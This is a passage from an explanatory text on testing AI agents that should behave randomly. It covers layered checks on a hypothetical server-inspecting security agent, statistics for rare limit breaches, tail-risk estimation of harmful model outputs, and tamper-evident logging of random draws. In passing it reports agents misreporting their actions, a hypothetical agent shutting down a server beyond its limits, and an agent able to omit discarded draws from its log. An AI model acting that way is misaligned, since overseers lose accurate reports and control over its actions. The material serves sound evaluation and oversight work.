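Even when a task has a right answer, agreement between runs is an imperfect sign that the agent has found it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and found that agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they followed four or more. But on the hardest tasks, the marking scheme counted 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour as wrong. The paper attributes most of these to agents that had committed to a wrong answer.

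### Judging runs that take different paths

Some newer methods tolerate variation instead of penalising it. *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) describes one that GitHub developed for agents that operate software through its screens. An agent might wait for a loading screen one day and not see it the next, and a rigid test would report a failure even though the agent had done its job.

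Their method learns from two to ten successful runs. It combines them into a map of the screens the agent passed through, using a language model to decide in doubtful cases whether two screens are equivalent. It then looks for screens that lie on every route to success. In a search task, for example, the search dialog is essential and the loading screen is optional. A new run passes if it reaches all the essential screens in the right order, whatever else it does in between. In tests on one software extension, the method classified every run correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. The method was less accurate at identifying whether the agent or the software had caused a failure.

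This method handles permitted variation well, but it cannot check required variation because it judges each run separately. If the agent inspects different servers in the example runs, the method will treat the choice of server as optional, and an agent that always inspects server 3 will pass. If the examples all happen to show server 3, the method may treat that server as essential and reject correct runs. With only two example runs, a sound agent will inspect the same server in both a quarter of the time.

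The method also ignores extra steps, so an agent that shut down server 2 on its way to a proper inspection of server 3 could pass. Mittal and Sharma plan to add forbidden paths. Red Hat's tests already check for some forbidden actions, and the guide recommends looking at the tool calls as well as the reply, because an agent may write that it can't do something and then do it. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge a run in progress and limits how often the test raises a false alarm. This could stop an agent before it does damage, but the test still judges only a single run.

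In property-based testing, the tester replaces the single correct output with a rule that every output must obey, and a program searches for violations using thousands of random inputs. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* recommends this for code written by language models. Its example rule is that each number in a sorted list must be no larger than the next, but GenProg's empty list would also have satisfied that rule. The essay warns that a complete specification of a real application is often harder to write than the application itself.

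### Four layers and a scorecard

An evaluation of the security agent can combine these ideas in four layers:

1. Limits: the tester checks every run for forbidden behaviour. The agent must inspect exactly one server each night and must never shut one down. A single breach is enough to fail it.
2. Distribution: she compares the number of inspections of each server with the stated probabilities.
3. Independence: she checks whether earlier choices help to predict later ones.
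4. Result: she checks whether the behaviour serves its purpose. A program plays the intruder, studies the agent's code and past choices, and leaves a harmless test file on one server. The attack succeeds unless the agent reports the file that night.

The layers should match what the designer wants. For the research system, she would check only the limits and the result, since she has no view on how its proofs should vary.

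Suppose she tests three security agents for 1,000 simulated nights each. The intruder program studies the first 500 nights and attacks on each of the last 500, always with an up-to-date log. She sets the required results beforehand.

| Check | Required | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits: nights with a breach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distribution: inspections of servers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | χ² of at most 11.3 | 262, 241, 255, 242 (χ² = 1.3) | 255, 244, 258, 243 (χ² = 0.7) | 246, 259, 238, 257 (χ² = 1.2) |
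| Independence: nights with the same server as the night before | 215 to 285 out of 999 | 243 | 0 | 256 |
| Result: successful attacks out of 500 | at most 400 | 378 | 500 | 371 |
| Verdict | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Agent B never inspects the same server two nights in a row. Its counts are the most even of the three, but the intruder succeeds every time by attacking the server agent B inspected the night before. Agent C chooses as well as agent A, but one night it mistook a backup for an attack and shut down server 2.

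A sound agent would fail each of the three statistical checks at most 1% of the time, and at least one of them about 2% of the time. Counting repeats is a crude check for independence, and it would miss the sixteen-night schedule that contains every pair of servers once. The intruder program should therefore try several ways of predicting the next choice. The result layer can also expose a fault unrelated to randomness. For example, if an agent chose servers perfectly but overlooked half of the test files on those it inspected, the intruder would succeed 87.5% of the time.

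Averaging the layers would hide why an agent failed. Agent C passes three of the four layers and would score 75%, ahead of agent B's 50%, even though it is the only agent that shut down a server. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare but catastrophic harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports every measure separately and requires testers to set minimum results before the runs.

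Agent A's pass can be positive evidence that the agent is good enough, beyond showing that the tester found no fault. Server 2 received the fewest inspections, 241. A 95% confidence interval for its inspection probability is about 21.6% to 26.8%, so an intruder who always attacked it would probably succeed no more than 78.4% of the time. That is good enough if the designer has decided to tolerate success rates of up to 80%. With 24 inspections in only 100 nights, the interval would start at about 17%, which allows a success rate of about 83%, so the right verdict would be "inconclusive".

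### Violations too rare to see

Agent A's clean record on the limits is weaker evidence than it looks. If it broke a limit with probability p on each night, it would get through 1,000 nights without a breach with probability (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%

The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. An agent that commits a forbidden act once in 10,000 nights on average will commit none in 1,000 nights about 90% of the time. She would need to test for about 30,000 nights to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such act. She could also easily have missed Agent C's fault. If it shuts down a server once in 1,000 nights on average, a 1,000-night test would miss the fault 37% of the time.

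If an agent runs every night and breaches a limit in an average of one in 10,000 runs, a company that uses it has a roughly 3.6% chance of a breach each year. If 10,000 companies used it, there would be about one breach every night. Where possible, the designer should enforce a limit with ordinary code, for example by giving the agent no permission to shut down servers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends counting the attempts that such a barrier blocks. Otherwise, an agent that tried to shut down a server every week would have the same clean record as one that never tried.

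Some limits, such as a ban on helping with crimes, are too vague for a permission system to enforce, so the tester has to estimate how often the model breaks them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%.

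Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

estimated rate = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 1/2,000 as likely under the real model, the estimated rate for the real model is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the real model would probably contain none. In their tests, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the tester needs access to the model's internals, and the unsafe version has to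 misbehave in the same ways as the real one. Rewording a request could also change the rate by several orders of magnitude. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes a related method with agents in mind, since even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen regularly with a billion users.

Another way is to forecast the worst request from milder ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test request how likely the model is to misbehave, even if it never does so in the test. They then take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score:

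score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million (1 in 10⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, which means probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60.

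When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real users' toxic prompts, and it underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models. One possible cause is that a dangerous kind of request was too rare to appear in the test set, so even a perfect extrapolation from the other requests would miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

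Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. But the model always writes its most probable next token in their tests, so they measure only how behaviour varies between prompts. They would miss a shutdown that followed an ordinary prompt and happened only because of an unlucky random draw. They also warn that their probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often failures will happen in real use.

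*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real conversations instead. Testers take the beginnings of past conversations, let a new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The developer can publish the expected rates before release and compare them with the rates observed afterwards. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the files and databases as they were at the time. Eshra and colleagues add that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

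### What a fixed seed can test

Engineers often fix the seed of a random number generator so they can repeat a run. If someone investigating agent C restored the seed and the other conditions of that night, she might be able to watch the agent shut down server 2 again and find out why.

A tester can't use a fixed seed to check the distribution. If she ran a sound agent 1,000 times from the same seed, it would pick the same server every time and fail. If she used the seeds 1 to 1,000, it would probably pass, but so would a copy that always starts with seed 42 in real use, because the test doesn't show which seed the agent normally uses. To check the property the designer wants, she has to start the agent afresh many times, with the same source of randomness and settings as in real use. That is also how researchers noticed the fixed seed in the sandbox where Gemini models ran their code.

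The temperature setting causes a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, which makes a model choose its most probable token. The remaining differences between runs come from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. They note that this may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice. A temperature of zero also removes nearly all the intended variation from a security agent that relies on the language model to make the draw, and nobody has specified the odds of what remains. The setting need not affect the draw if the agent gets its number from an outside tool.

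The tester can replace such a tool with one that returns 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85 in turn, and check that the agent inspects servers 1, 2, 3 and 4. These four runs, plus a few with numbers close to the boundaries, test how the agent converts a number into a choice. For ordinary code, that may be enough if she also tests the real random source and confirms that the agent uses it. A language model may sometimes ignore the tool, as Gemma 4 mostly did when one action offered a larger prize, so she still needs many runs under normal conditions.

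### Recording a random choice

When a manager asks why the agent inspected server 3 on the night of a break-in at server 2, the agent can write a plausible explanation whether or not it made a proper draw. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* asks testers to report how complete the record of each run is. For a random choice, a useful record would contain

- the version of the specification in force, with the options and their probabilities
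- the random number, its source and the time of the draw
- the draw's serial number
- the rule that converts the number into a choice
- every action the agent took or tried to take.

If the number was 0.62 and the rule is to multiply by four, round down and add one, anyone can work out that 0.62 × 4 = 2.48 and that the agent should have inspected server 3. If somebody drew again until a preferred server came up, the discarded draws leave gaps in the serial numbers. The tool that supplies the numbers should keep this count, because an agent could leave discarded draws out of its own log. The operator can commit to the seed in advance, as in the school lottery, to show that nobody chose the number afterwards.

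The record must not help the intruder, so it should stay secret until the inspection has started and should never reveal the generator's internal state. With a generator like the Mersenne Twister, an intruder could predict later random numbers from the published ones alone, so an agent with a public log needs a cryptographically secure generator.

### When variation becomes an excuse

The designer of the security agent can reasonably tell the manager that one break-in is no evidence of a fault, because guessing works three times in four even against a perfect agent. Three break-ins in a row would happen 42% of the time. Twenty in a row would happen only 0.3% of the time, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

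The designer of agent C might give the same answer, arguing that the agent is supposed to be unpredictable and that shutting down server 2 was one of the unusual responses it sometimes tries. If nobody had written down the limits, the manager could hardly prove her wrong, because almost any behaviour is possible under some random rule. If the specification already banned shutdowns, her argument fails, because the agent was only supposed to choose at random which server to inspect.

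The designer could excuse a faulty distribution in the same way. When Gemini-3.1 Pro played the security agent, it strongly favoured server C. If she saw these results before setting the target probabilities, she could claim that she had always considered C the most important server and choose probabilities that matched the counts exactly, which would make χ² zero. She could also keep adding runs until the agent happened to pass, or drop a check that it had failed.

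Before the test, the designer should therefore date and store the specification, including the limits, the probabilities, the number of runs and the result required at each layer. This also protects her from a manager who treats every break-in as a malfunction. If a run later reveals a danger that nobody thought of, she can add a limit. She should then search the old logs for breaches of it, since the earlier tests didn't check for them.
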